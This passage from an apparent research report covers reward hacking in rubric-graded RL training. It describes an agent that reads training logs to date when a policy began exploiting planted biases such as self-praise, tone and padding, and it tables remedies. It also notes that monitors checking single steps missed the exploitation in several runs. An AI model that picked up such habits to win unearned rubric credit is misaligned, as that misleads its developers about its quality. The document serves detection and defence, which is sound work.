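Another way to detect exploitation is to read what the policy writes. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for the step when exploitation began. They tested it in CHERRL, their environment with a planted bonus, where they could calculate that step from information hidden from the agent. The agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not which part of a score came from the bonus.

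The agent compares early and late answers, proposes a habit that the policy may have learned, and writes code to count it. It then narrows down when the habit took hold and checks high-scoring answers for examples. If no proposed habit passes these checks, the agent raises no alert. The table gives the dates from the best version, which used the model Qwen3.5-Plus.

| Task and planted bias | Calculated onset (range) | Agent's date | Error in steps |
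|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 4 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 5 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 6 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 7 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 16 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 82 |

The specialised agent's average error is 20 steps, mostly because of the format bias, which spread slowly and had no sharp onset. The agent's estimate for that run still falls within the calculated range. Across the six runs, the specialised agent's errors total 120 steps, while those of Claude Code, a general coding agent, total 198 to 420, depending on the model behind it. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the exploitation in three runs. A single answer with a closing blessing looks harmless, and the pattern only becomes clear when later answers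 are compared with earlier ones.

Because the agent relies on that contrast, it can tell when exploitation began only after the exploitation has gone on for some time. A developer could then return to an earlier saved version. The agent also names the habit, so the developer could write a criterion against it before resuming training. Wang and colleagues suggest using detected patterns to improve the reward but have not yet tried it.

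All six runs contained exploitation, so these errors don't measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm in a run without exploitation. The planted features were also easier to define than padding. Plotting average answer length doesn't require an agent, but an agent that found answers growing from 2,000 to 6,000 characters would still have to decide how much of the new text was useful.

### Costs and remaining flaws

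| Remedy | Extra cost | Flaw it addresses | Flaw it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed negative criteria | A few more criteria to write and grade | No penalty for known faults | Faults that nobody listed |
| Random or Block Dropout | Almost none | Dependence on one criterion, or on a group of similar ones | Criteria that reward padding on average |
| Rubrics revised during training | Repeated comparisons and rewriting | Faults that first appear in training | Bias in the model that revises the criteria |
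| RubricArmor | Several model calls per rubric, before training | Bad answers that can score full marks | Good answers that score too low |
| Self-internalization gap | Extra sampling and scoring by the policy | Training too long under an inaccurate judge | A rubric that rewards the wrong things |
| Log-reading agent | An agent's time on each set of logs | Recognisable habits that training has spread | Text whose value is disputed |

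Replacing the training judge with a more accurate one removes most false credit but costs more per answer. Like dropout and the two detection methods, it does not change the criteria themselves. Dropout and a negative criterion are cheap enough to use together, as long as the negative criterion is never dropped.

None of the automatic methods is certain to fix the nursemaid's elbow rubric. RubricArmor might add a criterion against padding if its quality judge gave a poor rating to a long answer with full marks. But its attacks never test whether a good answer scores too low, so the requirement to use each synonym twice could remain after every round. To find that fault, someone has to grade the one-sentence answer, see that it scores 0.25, and ask which of the twelve missed criteria a parent or doctor would want it to meet.
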